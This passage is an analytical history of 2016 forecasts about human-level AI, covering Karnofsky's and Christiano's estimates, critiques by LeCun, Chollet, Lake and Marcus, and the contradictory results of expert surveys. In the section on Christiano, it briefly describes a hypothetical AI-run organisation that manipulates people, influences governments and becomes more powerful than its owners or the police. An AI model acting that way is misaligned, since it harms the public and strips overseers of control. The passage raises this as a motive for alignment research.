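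The forecast now looks better than the arguments for it. Chatbots with the abilities he described came about six years later than he had hoped, and they used transformers trained on far more than 10 billion words. But he was right that these abilities could come from predicting text, without a separate program for common sense. By the end of the period he forecast, language models were also doing a good deal of professional work. Researchers still disagreed over whether any system had reached human level in general, so the main forecast either failed or came close, depending on how human level is defined. Many people who thought his dates absurd in 2016 would have expected a much clearer failure.

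### AlphaGo as evidence

Between Sutskever's email and the two May forecasts, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. AlphaGo used one deep network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, while a search program looked ahead through possible sequences of moves. The networks learned first from human games and then from games AlphaGo played against itself.

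Shakirov called AlphaGo a powerful AGI in its own very simple world. He thought that if researchers extended its learning method to continuous actions, such as moving a limb, it would be a real AGI in the real world, provided the method worked well on hard real-world tasks. Meeting that condition is most of the problem. Go has exact rules, and a program can play millions of practice games, each with a clear winner, but a program learning to run a company or a laboratory would have none of these advantages.

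In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) listed AlphaGo among recent successes but thought it debatable whether its strength should count as surprising, given how much money and hardware had gone into it. Sutskever later wrote that DeepMind had rented 5,000 graphics cards from another Google laboratory for the project.

The heavy spending makes AlphaGo weaker evidence that algorithms had suddenly improved, but stronger evidence that known methods get better results with more computing power, as the scaling hypothesis requires. However, AlphaGo also relied on a search method from outside deep learning to beat Lee, so it fits prosaic AGI better than the claim that existing networks only need to be bigger.

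Karnofsky also used AlphaGo to counter the common intuition that machines will struggle with creativity. Commentators had called some of its moves creative. From talking to AI researchers, he had come to think that creative ideas are not a major obstacle for a system that has a strong model of its problem and a way to judge solutions. Go provides both through its rules and final score, so the example doesn't show how a machine would get a model or a way to judge solutions in a subject where these are less clearly defined.

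### Karnofsky's 10% and 1%

Karnofsky's forecast was about transformative AI, which he defined roughly as AI that causes a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system would also qualify if it could do, unaided and at similar cost, the work of most of the world's full-time jobs, or of jobs that pay more than half of the world's wages. So would a system that could do everything human scientists do to develop a technology that causes such a transition. He intended the term to be mostly less demanding than AGI, because AI might transform the world while lacking many human abilities. So a person's date for transformative AI should usually be earlier than their date for AGI.

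Karnofsky looked at expert surveys and hardware trends, but gave more weight to conversations with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He described all three as close friends and relatively junior researchers, and warned that they were not a representative sample. Amodei and Olah later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

The advisers spent several months on a document about "core open problems". They listed kinds of human reasoning that researchers had not managed to reproduce, and discussed research that might lead to progress on each. Open Philanthropy then brought them together with three other early-career researchers, and the six continued to refine the list.

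The exercise addressed a disagreement about what AI would need. Karnofsky distinguished intellectual functions, such as studying physics or writing a memo, from the algorithms underneath them. As in the dispute over the cortex, AI might require either a very large number of specialised insights or a few advances that improve almost everything at once. He thought neuroscience and AI research were compatible with both views, though recent progress in deep learning gave some support to the second. A short list of open problems with overlapping solutions would also support it.

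Karnofsky wrote that the list of problems was not clearly very long. He thought that many of them might have overlapping solutions, and that many might be solved by further extending and improving deep learning. In his view, none clearly required large numbers of major breakthroughs or decades of trial and error. He contrasted this with growing meat from stem cells, where he could identify several steps that would involve long experiments and regulatory delays. But he named unsupervised learning as a problem that might prove very difficult and slow progress dramatically.

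From this he concluded that there was "a live possibility" that deep learning would lead to transformative AI with further exploration, and perhaps one to three breakthroughs as general as deep learning itself. Because of the "perhaps", the statement covers everything from the same-algorithms version, with no breakthroughs, to deep learning plus three breakthroughs. Three would be a lot, since by Karnofsky's own comparison each would have to be as general as the discovery behind nearly all the recent successes he listed.

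He gave his probability for the following 20 years at two levels:

- At least 10%, with moderate robustness. He was fairly but not highly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would also arrive at 10% or more.
- At least 1%, with high robustness. He was highly confident that such an investigation would not go below this.

Both figures are minimums, not medians. If the yearly chance were constant and the total chance reached exactly 10% after 20 years, it would take more than 130 years to reach 50%. Karnofsky allowed for delays this long, writing in a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that transformative AI was "quite plausibly more than 100 years away".

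Karnofsky wrote that he would have given a much smaller probability if the advisers had found more problems, and more varied ones, or had given lower odds themselves. Their combined views pointed to 10% or more. He gave at most 5% each to competitive stem-cell meat in the same period and to an extremely effective drug against many kinds of cancer, so the 10% was higher than his default figure for a dramatic new technology.

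The main weakness is that outsiders couldn't check the exercise. Karnofsky did not publish the list of problems, and admitted that he could not expect to convince readers who did not know the advisers. Failing to find an obstacle is also weak evidence that none exists when there may be obstacles nobody has thought of, and he called it highly possible that the group had missed many core problems. Researchers who had chosen to work on deep learning were perhaps less likely than others to notice its limits, and Karnofsky himself mentioned the danger of an echo chamber.

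Open Philanthropy requested conversations with 35 AI researchers outside its circle and had held 25 by the time of the companion post. It met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected, but a few prominent researchers who might have been very sceptical declined to talk, and most of those who agreed had not spent much time on the potential risks of advanced AI. The conversations are better evidence that the plan seemed reasonable than that the 10% was right. The 20-year period ends in 2036, and even then a single outcome could not show that 10% was the right minimum.

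Karnofsky acted on the estimate by giving the subject more senior staff time in 2016 than Open Philanthropy's other areas. He considered staff time scarcer than money, and expected few good grants to be ready that year. He chose a 20-year horizon because philanthropy can take decades to build a research field, so a grant-maker has to treat a possible event 20 years away as urgent. If he had thought the chance of transformative AI in that period was negligible, he would still have kept the subject, but at a lower priority.

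The estimate also changed his mind about technical research. He had once thought that AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that safety work done today would probably be irrelevant. That argument is much weaker if transformative AI arrives within 20 years, because the methods have less time to change. He could reach this conclusion without thinking early arrival was likely, as long as the chance was high enough to justify work that would be useful in that case.

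### Christiano's reasons for working on prosaic AGI

Six months later Christiano made the same kind of argument in more detail about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. His evidence was not independent of Karnofsky's, because in June 2016 he had written a paper on practical safety problems with Karnofsky's three advisers and two others, and Karnofsky had already mentioned Christiano's ideas as a promising line of research.

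Christiano put the chance that people would build prosaic AGI at more than 10%. He saw no convincing argument against it, and thought the previous 30 years had shown that learning algorithms with a lot of data and computation could do surprisingly well compared with methods that require researchers to understand how thinking works. If prosaic AGI was possible, he thought there was a significant chance of broadly human-level AGI within 10 to 20 years (by 2026 to 2036). He gave no number for "significant", and the estimate is conditional, so it doesn't give his overall timeline.

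Christiano also imagined asking someone in 1990 to describe a concrete way an AGI might work. He thought that person could easily have given a 10 to 20% chance to the same group of methods he had in mind in 2016. He didn't claim that anyone in 1990 had actually done so, but his guess suggests that he saw prosaic AGI as an old possibility that recent results had made more plausible.

Christiano's picture of prosaic AGI was narrower than his definition. He thought researchers could already write code that might produce superhuman reinforcement learning, given enough computing power and enough time spent adjusting its settings. This is close to the same-algorithms version. He thought they certainly lacked a method of alignment. They could write a program that learned to maximise a score, but they had no comparable program that learned to serve human wishes.

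Christiano's example was an automated organisation that uses reinforcement learning to maximise its profit. It might sell cheaper products, but it might also manipulate people or influence governments. Existing laws could restrain it while it was weak, but he worried about what would happen once such systems became more powerful than their owners or the police.

So he argued that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research, and focused on it himself, though he never claimed that it was the most likely route to AGI. He did so partly because he guessed that an hour of alignment work is perhaps ten times as important if AI arrives within 15 years as it is if AI arrives later. Alignment work has diminishing returns, and if AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, so an extra hour adds more.

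The effect on priorities is large. If p is the probability of early arrival and an hour counts ten times as much in that case, the share of the work's expected value that comes from early arrival is

10p / (10p + 1 − p)

A researcher with p = 10% gets a share of about 53%, so more than half of the value of her work depends on an early arrival she thinks is unlikely. The share falls to 25% if the weight is 3 instead of 10, so the result depends heavily on a number that Christiano only guessed. He also thought prosaic AGI was much more likely if AI came early, since there would be less time to discover anything else. Someone who plans mainly for early AI should therefore plan mainly for known methods.

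Prosaic AGI was also practical to work on, because researchers already had versions of the methods it would use and could start immediately. Christiano argued that not knowing the final details was a limited handicap. If the most likely design had a 25% chance of being right, a researcher could simply assume it, and knowing the right design in advance would make her at most about four times as productive. Even if AGI turned out to need a new idea, it would probably still use many of the same techniques, so some of the work would carry over.

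The opposition Christiano discussed came mainly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California. Some of its researchers thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible, and that safety required a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that no solution exists, because that means ruling out every possible approach. He also argued that strong evidence of infeasibility would be valuable, since it might persuade AI developers to choose a different route or to coordinate. The two sides disagreed about whether the research could succeed, though both could have accepted his 10% estimate.

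Musk had reasoned similarly about DeepMind. After guessing that its chance would likely pass 10%, he wrote that it is far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. That is advice for when underestimating a competitor would do more harm than overestimating it, and it applies even if the competitor is unlikely to succeed.

Very high stakes can seem to justify work on almost anything, which makes this kind of reasoning dangerous. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous outcome outweighs every other consideration. Karnofsky had argued against such reasoning before, so he took care to show that his 10% came from an investigation and was more than a refusal to say zero. Christiano's calculation also depends on the size of the probability. If early arrival has a 10% chance, it accounts for about half the value of the work.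 If it has only a 1% chance, the figure Karnofsky considered highly robust, the share is about 9%, and most of the effort should go to the later and less familiar forms of AI.

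## Why most researchers in 2016 expected to need new ideas

Christiano found no convincing argument against prosaic AGI, but several prominent researchers thought deep learning still lacked something essential. François Chollet, the Google engineer who created the deep learning library Keras, wrote in *Is Deep Learning, AI Overhyped?* (2016) that the field had gone from terrible to really good at recognising images and speech, and that many people, mostly outside deep learning research, extrapolated too much from that. Facebook's AI research director Yann LeCun, the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and the psychologist Gary Marcus made related criticisms. All four expected deep learning to be part of the answer, so their views fit the weakest version of the claim, deep learning plus breakthroughs.

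### Impossible or too expensive

A critic who says that scaling won't work may mean that a larger network could never do the task, however much data and computing power it had, or that it could, but would cost more than anyone will pay for a long time. Only the first claim contradicts the scaling hypothesis. Someone can consistently accept the hypothesis, agree with the second claim and have a long timeline.

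LeCun made both objections on a single slide of his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France on 4 February 2016. LeCun (2016), in *L'apprentissage Profond*, estimated the brain's speed from its number of neurons, the connections (synapses) per neuron and the signals through each connection per second:

10¹¹ × 10⁴ × 10 = 10¹⁶ operations per second

A $3,000 graphics card of the time did about 8 × 10¹² operations per second. LeCun considered a gap of 10,000 times between computers and the brain, but thought it was probably more like a million because synapses are complicated. A factor of a million is about 20 doublings, or 30 years if computing power doubles every 18 months, so he wrote "2045?" on the slide. He also doubted that the doublings would continue that long. Even someone who thought that only computing power was missing would get a distant date from this estimate.

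LeCun then added, "Compute power is not the whole story", and wrote that researchers needed to understand the principles of learning and intelligence, an objection that would hold however much compute grew.

His 2045 date, like Moravec's forecasts, also depends heavily on the budget, because he compares a brain with one card. Ten thousand such cards would have cost $30 million, and a million would have cost $3 billion, before electricity. Making them work together would have been very difficult.

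### Learning from little experience

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, by four cognitive scientists (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016), was the most detailed criticism published in 2016. It compared people with DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. Its network estimates the total future score for each possible joystick move, and the program usually picks the move with the highest estimate. DeepMind trained it on 49 games, and it reached human level or better on 29.

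It did badly on Frostbite, a 1983 game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes before time runs out. Each jump onto a fresh floe adds a piece, and the player must then reach the finished igloo safely, so success requires planning several steps ahead.

| Player | Practice | Score as a share of the professional's |
|---|---|---|
| Professional gamer | about 2 hours | 100% (4,335 points) |
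| DQN | 924 hours | under 10% |
| DQN with improved replay | 2 hours | under 3.5% |
| The same | 116 hours | 19% |
| The same | 231 hours | 46% |
| The same | 924 hours | 83% |
| Two of the paper's authors | 15 to 20 minutes | 155% and 180% |

Random play scores about 1.5%. "Replay" means the program trains repeatedly on stored moments from earlier games. The authors' own scores come from single informal sessions, played after watching two minutes of expert video, so the exact percentages mean little. But the original DQN practiced almost 500 times as long as the professional and still scored less than a tenth as much.

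Lake and his colleagues thought people learn faster because they build a model of how the game works, then use it to plan. They proposed new goals to test this, such as dying as quickly as possible, getting as close to 300 points as possible without going over, or barely beating a friend. They expected a competent player to switch goals with little or no extra practice. The DQN would need retraining, because it had learned which moves raise the score and had no separate model of the game to reuse.

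They made a similar argument about handwriting. A person who sees one example of an unfamiliar letter can recognise it, draw it and divide it into strokes. After training on five alphabets, the best neural classifiers made errors on 23% of new characters, compared with 4% for people. With six times as much training data, their error rate was still two to three times the human rate. The paper attributed part of the human advantage to compositionality, the ability to build new concepts from familiar parts. For example, someone can understand a strange two-wheeled vehicle by recognising its wheels, motor and handlebars.

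A reviewer of an early draft objected that comparing people with the DQN on Frostbite was unfair, because people come to the game after years of dealing with objects, animals and other games, while the DQN starts from nothing. Lake and his colleagues agreed, and said machines needed this prior knowledge. A supporter of scaling could accept that too, and propose to supply the knowledge by training on many other tasks first.

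There was already some evidence for this reply. After training on 13 Atari games, a program called Actor-Mimic could reach scores on new games in one or two million frames that might otherwise take four or five million. At 60 frames a second, that cut roughly 20 hours of play to between 5 and 9, though people reportedly needed only a few minutes.

Lake and colleagues wrote that the hope of getting the rest from much more data, richer tasks and far more computing power deserved exploration, but they weren't sure it was realistic. They argued that evolution had built the brain by varying its structure over millions of years, whereas gradient descent only adjusts the weights within a structure someone has already chosen. It might therefore fail "regardless of how much training data are available". This objection, that the approach might never work, has much less support than the rest of the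 paper. The Frostbite results show only how much practice the network needed. 924 hours of simulated play is not much for a computer, though that much practice would be a much bigger problem for a robot that breaks when it falls.

Later Atari programs first met the challenge by training on more data. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set, including Frostbite, but it needed nearly 80 billion frames, about 400 times as many as the DQN had for each game. In 2021 EfficientZero beat the human median across 26 games after two hours of play on each, but it scored only about 300 points on Frostbite.

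Large language models have since provided a better test of whether prior training can make up the difference. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that the best leading model scored about 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), it reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with standard supporting software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. This supports the reply that broad prior training can take the place of built-in knowledge, but it doesn't show that the model needs as little total experience as a person, because its prior training was enormous.

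### Unsupervised learning as the missing piece

After AlphaGo's victory, a post on the technology site Slashdot claimed that true AI needed no big new breakthroughs. Information Age's *DeepMind’s AlphaGo victory not true AI, says Facebook’s AI chief* quotes LeCun's reply that this was "completely, utterly, ridiculously wrong". He compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the cake itself, supervised learning as the icing, and reinforcement learning as the cherry. He said researchers could make the icing and the cherry but did not know how to make the cake.

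Yann LeCun's cake analogy became famous after his December 2016 keynote at NIPS, the main machine learning conference. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) dates the analogy to that talk, although he had evidently used it before.

Behind the cake was an argument about information, which LeCun (2017) set out in *A Path to AI*, a set of slides from the following month. He estimated how much each kind of learning asks a machine to predict:

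- **Reinforcement learning:** a few bits, and only for some of the samples.
- **Supervised learning:** 10 to 10,000 bits per sample.
- **Unsupervised learning:** millions of bits per sample, for example when a program predicts the next frames of a video. LeCun warned that these bits were unreliable.

LeCun quoted Hinton's calculation that the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and a person lives for about 10⁹ seconds, which leaves about 10⁵ synapses to set per second. That much information could come from the senses but not from rewards or spoken corrections. ImageNet is a smaller example. A label that picks one of 1,000 categories carries at most 10 bits, so 1.2 million labels carry at most 12 million bits, or 0.2 bits for each of AlexNet's 60 million parameters.

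This objection is mostly that the method is missing something. LeCun thought animals and people get common sense from experience. A bigger network trained on labels would still lack that experience. Sutskever had also called unsupervised learning unsolved, while Shakirov thought the field already had it.

The disagreement came partly from the data each had in mind. LeCun's main example was video, where many futures are plausible. A program that minimises its average error will predict a blurry mixture of them. The abstract of his NIPS keynote, *Predictive Learning*, identifies this partial predictability as the main technical difficulty. LeCun hoped that adversarial training would help. One network produces predictions and a second is trained to tell them from real examples, which trains the first to predict one sharp, plausible future.

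Predicting text avoids most of the difficulty. Language models already gave each possible next word its own probability, so they never had to average "cat" with "dog". LeCun's slides even listed filling in missing words as an example of predictive learning. But nobody had shown that predicting words on a much larger scale would produce common sense.

One of his examples was the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large/small", in which the reader must work out what "it" refers to. By 2019, language models trained on large amounts of ordinary text and then on a smaller set of labelled examples answered about 90% of a standard set of such questions correctly. In slides from October of that year, LeCun (2019) relabelled the cake "self-supervised learning", in which a machine predicts any part of its input from the parts it observes.

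So LeCun was right that the missing piece was important, and Shakirov was closer to right about how much of it already existed. Language models succeeded by combining the transformer with word prediction, a much older technique, rather than through adversarial training, which LeCun had called "extremely promising". Supporters of the same-algorithms version can count this combination as engineering, while LeCun's supporters can reasonably call it one of the breakthroughs he asked for.

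In a September 2016 piece, summarised on O'Reilly's author page *Yann LeCun*, he also listed reasoning, attention and episodic memory (memory of particular events) alongside unsupervised learning as areas that needed new ideas. Attention, which lets a network select the relevant parts of its input, was already used in translation and became the basis of the transformer in 2017. LeCun still did not think text prediction was enough for human intelligence. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, September 2026) reported that he considered language models "not a viable path" to that goal.

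### Generalising beyond the training data

Chollet made the clearest impossibility objection in May 2017, in *The limitations of deep learning*, an essay on the Keras blog. He described a trained network as a chain of smooth geometric transformations, like the movements of someone uncrumpling a paper ball. Each layer bends the space of inputs a little until, for example, pictures of cats lie in one region and pictures of dogs in another. Training can find such a transformation only if one exists and the examples cover the space densely. Chollet argued that most computer programs can't be expressed as a smooth transformation.

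From this he concluded that programming, the scientific method, long-term planning and algorithm-like manipulation of data were out of reach "no matter how much data you throw at them". For example, he said that even if a company collected millions of product descriptions, along with the code engineers had written for each, a deep learning model could not learn to read a new description and produce the code. He thought even learning to sort a list was tremendously difficult.

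Chollet's explanation is weaker than his conclusion. He wrote that for most tasks, no "practically-sized" network could do the job, training might not find one that could, or the right data might not exist. The first is a limit on resources, and the third may be too. "No matter how much data" would be justified only for tasks that no network of any size could represent or learn.

The sorting example had a reply even then. Lake and his colleagues had cited the Neural Turing Machine, a network that had learned to copy and sort sequences using an external memory it could read and write. A network can also produce a program as text without its own layers having to behave like that program. It only needs to predict the code piece by piece, and an ordinary computer can then run it. Chollet himself thought computer programs were a likely basis for more abstract reasoning.

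Chollet's prediction about coding failed most clearly. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026. This is the company's own figure and measures quantity rather than quality, but Chollet had said in 2017 that no amount of data would make such a model possible. His prediction about the scientific method is less settled. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

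Chollet also distinguished local generalisation, which works only near the training examples, from the "extreme generalisation" of people, who can handle situations unlike any they have experienced. He thought a deep network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches to learn to land a rocket on the moon, whereas people worked out the physics and succeeded in a few. The example doesn't show that the network would fail in the end. A simulator would greatly reduce the number of real launches, though somebody would first have to know enough physics to build it.

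Marcus had criticised deep learning on similar grounds since 2012. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) listed ten concerns about the technique, including its need for large amounts of data, its difficulty in separating causation from correlation, and how easily small changes fooled it. He allowed that with infinite data and computing power, there might be little need for any other technique. That comes close to accepting the scaling hypothesis in principle, though it sets no limit on the scale required. But he argued that data are always finite, so no training set can cover the infinitely many possible sentences of a language.

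His main evidence was an experiment from 1997. He trained small networks to copy a number from input to output, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks copied the training numbers and some new even ones correctly, but failed on every odd number. Given 15 (1111 in binary), for instance, they produced 14 (1110). Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the correct value for the last output unit had always been 0 during training. Adding units or layers did not help.

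The examples fit two rules equally well, "copy the number" and "copy the number, then set the last digit to 0". People prefer the first because they have seen many rules like it. A network might learn the same preference from similarly broad experience, although Marcus noted that training his networks on odd numbers in a different context had not helped.

Transformers later did better at this kind of copying. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described "induction heads", components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. They work even on random sequences, so they apply a rule regardless of what the items are, which Marcus's networks could not do. They emerged from ordinary training, but in an architecture that makes copying easy. This is evidence against the need for hand-built symbolic rules, but it supports Marcus's more general point that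 structure matters.

Marcus also cited 2017 tests by Lake and Marco Baroni, in which recurrent networks learned simple commands but often failed to combine them in new ways. A network might learn "jump" and "walk twice" but fail at "jump twice". In 2022 Zhou and colleagues at Google got a large language model to solve at least 99% of these commands from 14 examples, by prompting it to break each command into parts. In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported that a standard transformer could match people at combining made-up words, after training on many small artificial languages. That result makes it hard to argue that neural networks cannot learn to do this at all.

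### Marcus's tests and the complaints that remain

Marcus proposed four challenges for AI and mentioned some everyday questions that he thought deep learning could do little to answer. These are easier to check than general claims about understanding.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Everyday questions, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt | Passed. Current chatbots answer them routinely. |
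| A science exam for 13- and 14-year-olds | Mostly passed in 2019, when the Allen Institute's Aristo program got over 90% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams. |
| Open-ended questions about any video | Partly passed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.8% on the VideoMME benchmark in May 2025, but its questions are multiple-choice. |
| Using what it learned in one video game to play another | Partly passed. In 2024 DeepMind's SIMA agent, after training on several games, did nearly as well on an unseen one as an agent trained on that game. |
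| A robot that builds tents or IKEA shelves from instructions | Apparently not passed in general. Robot arms assembled an IKEA chair frame in 2018, but researchers had programmed the sequence of steps. |

Later models may have trained on Marcus's paper, so their answers to the everyday questions he published in it are weaker evidence than they look. But chatbots also answer new questions of the same kind, and training on his paper is a less convincing explanation for that.

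The complaint about data still stands. A child hears or reads something like 100 million words by the early teens. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 100,000 times as much. Using this much data makes training expensive, but developers valued the results enough to pay for the data and computing power. The need for data remains a serious obstacle in subjects where little exists, and for robots that have to collect experience in the real world.

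Irrelevant information still causes errors too. Marcus cited a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang in which adding a misleading sentence to a passage cut the average accuracy of 16 question-answering models from 75% to 36%. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), Rajeev and colleagues found that adding a remark about how much cats sleep to a maths problem more than doubled the chance that a reasoning model would get it wrong. Without the added text, the newer models made far fewer errors than the 2017 models did, so scale and better training seem to have reduced the weakness without removing it.

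Learning after training has changed less. Most language models have fixed weights once they are in use, while people keep learning every day. Models can use new information in their current input or save notes for later, but these are limited substitutes for the episodic memory that LeCun wanted. Developers can retrain a model on new material, but this costs money and can damage its existing skills.

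## Expert surveys of 2016 and their contradictory answers

Chollet, LeCun, Lake and Marcus were prominent critics, and their opinions may not have been typical of the field. In May and June 2016, around the time Karnofsky and Shakirov published their forecasts, a group led by Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts asked several hundred machine learning researchers when they expected human-level AI. The answers put it decades away, but how many decades depended heavily on how the group phrased the question.

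### The headline forecast

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the results of a survey sent to 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 352 replied. The invitation didn't mention the subject, which made the survey less likely to attract mainly enthusiasts. Respondents had somewhat less experience in the field than non-respondents (8.6 years against 11.1), but seniority did not predict the dates people forecast.

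The main question concerned HLMI, which in this survey exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance within 9 years (by 2025) and a 50% chance within 45 years (by 2061).

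To combine the answers, Grace and colleagues took three points from each respondent, such as the years by which HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. They fitted a smooth curve to the three points, Fᵢ(t), which gives that person's probability that HLMI arrives within t years. Then they averaged the curves of all n respondents:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

This average reaches 50% at 45 years. It can differ a lot from a typical respondent's answer, especially for early dates. For example, if one researcher in five gives a 50% chance within nine years and the other four give no chance, the average is 10%, though none of them gave that answer.

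Something similar probably happened here. The median respondent who named years gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 15 years, and the median respondent who stated probabilities gave it a 1% chance within 10 years. At least half of each group therefore gave it less than a 10% chance within nine years, and the headline figure came mostly from a minority who gave much higher numbers. That minority might have included believers in scaling, but the published results don't identify them.

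### Every task by 2061, every job by 2138

A smaller set of respondents answered a question about jobs instead. It defined full automation of labour as the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast for this was a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122 years, or by 2138. (The paper's abstract rounds this to 120 years.)

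These two forecasts are in an impossible order. Every occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation better and more cheaply. Full automation has to arrive at the same time as HLMI or earlier, which means that for any number of years t

P(full automation within t) ≥ P(HLMI within t)

The respondents put full automation 77 years later. Slow adoption by employers can't explain this gap, because the definition of full automation requires only that the machines could be built, though some descriptions of these surveys suggest that employers must also put them to work. The same is true of the similar gap in the 2023 survey, which kept that definition.

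The answers about single jobs have the same problem. The median respondent expected machines to have an even chance of replacing AI researchers in 50 years, ten years after the median date for machines that can do everything. The dates varied with where respondents had studied as undergraduates, but the conflict remained. Researchers who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and full automation in 104, while those from North American universities expected them in 74 and 169.

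The two forecasts came from different people, so no single respondent was necessarily inconsistent. But Grace's group assigned the questions at random, so the two sets of respondents should have held roughly the same beliefs. Either set would apparently have given the other date if asked the other question.

### Naming a year and stating a probability

Grace's group also varied the form of the answer, asking half of the respondents for the year by which an event would have a given probability and the other half for the probability of the event by a given year. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median answers to all four versions.

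| Event | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within a given time |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 15, 40 and 100 years | 1% in 10 years, 10% in 20, 30% in 40 |
| Full automation of labour | 50, 90 and 200 years | 0% in 10 years, 0.01% in 20, 3% in 50 |

These are the answers of the middle respondent, so they differ from the combined forecasts of 45 and 122 years. (For full automation, the paper's own supplement gives 100 years where AI Impacts gives 90.)

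A person who puts the 50% point 40 years away should also say that the chance within 40 years is 50%, but the median answer to that second question was 30%. In the paper's regression, naming years rather than probabilities lowered the logarithm of a person's median waiting time by an estimated 0.34, which shortened the wait by about 29% (e^(−0.34) ≈ 0.71).

The two effects compound each other. The median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI but 0.01% for full automation, a thousand times lower, even though full automation ought to be more likely.

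Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which form of question gives more accurate answers, so they averaged the two. The much-quoted 45 years therefore falls between an earlier forecast and a later one. In all four versions, a typical machine learning researcher in 2016 still did not expect human-level AI for at least four decades.

### Müller and Bostrom's easier target

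Grace's group had adapted its definition from an earlier survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which got 170 replies from 549 people in four groups in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom counted a machine as HLMI if it could match an ordinary person in most professions. This definition is much easier to meet than that of Grace's group, because it leaves out the hardest professions, compares machines with typical workers and sets no limit on cost.

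The median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The largest group, with 72 replies, was attendees of AGI conferences in Oxford, whose median for a 50% chance was 2040. The other groups' medians were 2048 or 2050. These figures exclude people who answered "never", as 28 respondents did when asked for a date with a 90% chance.

Muehlhauser considered only one of the four groups useful, the 29 of the 100 most-cited living AI researchers who replied. The participants in the other groups, and in most earlier surveys, were mainly enthusiasts, mostly not AI scientists, or not selected by an objective standard. The 29 gave a 10% chance by 2024, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070.

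The closest equivalent in the 2016 survey is the median of about 2057 from people who named years for HLMI. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, found it surprising that this date was later than in previous surveys when machine learning had made so much progress, but less surprising given the harder definition. It may be stranger that the harder definition made so little difference. The earlier definition required machines to do most professions as well as a typical worker, while HLMI required them to do every task better and at lower cost. This change added about seven years to the date from the most-cited researchers. Asking about jobs instead of tasks added fifty years, although it made the target no harder. The comparison between surveys is rough because they had different participants.

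Other surveys of the period gave similar dates. Participants at a 2011 conference on machine intelligence gave a median of 2050. In 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked almost the same question as Grace's group and got medians of 2061 from AI experts and 2065 from roboticists. But in a poll at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth, 41% of participants thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would.

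### What respondents thought about hardware, data and algorithms

A distant median forecast could mean that researchers rejected the scaling hypothesis, or that they accepted it but expected the necessary scale to take decades to reach. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what the same researchers thought about both scaling and timelines.

Müller and Bostrom came closest to asking people both how HLMI would be reached and when. Before asking about dates, they listed research approaches and asked which might contribute most to HLMI, allowing several choices. Artificial neural networks got 39.6%, faster hardware 37.3% and large datasets 35.5%. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%, and 32.5% chose methods completely unknown at the time. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between these choices and the dates people gave.

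That is some evidence that enthusiasm for neural networks or hardware wasn't associated with short timelines in 2012 and 2013. But respondents could tick several approaches, such as neural networks, hardware and unknown methods, and many must have done so, since the percentages add up to far more than 100. Those who chose neural networks also didn't necessarily think they were enough. Most of the replies came in around or shortly after AlexNet, before deep learning had changed much of the field.

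The 2016 survey asked how much the past decade's progress had depended on various inputs. Each participant received three of five questions, and 59 to 71 people answered each question.

| Change to the previous ten years | Median loss of AI progress |
|---|---|
| Half as many researchers | 30% |
| Computing costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% |
| Half the effort on training datasets | 40% |
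| Half the funding | 40% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |

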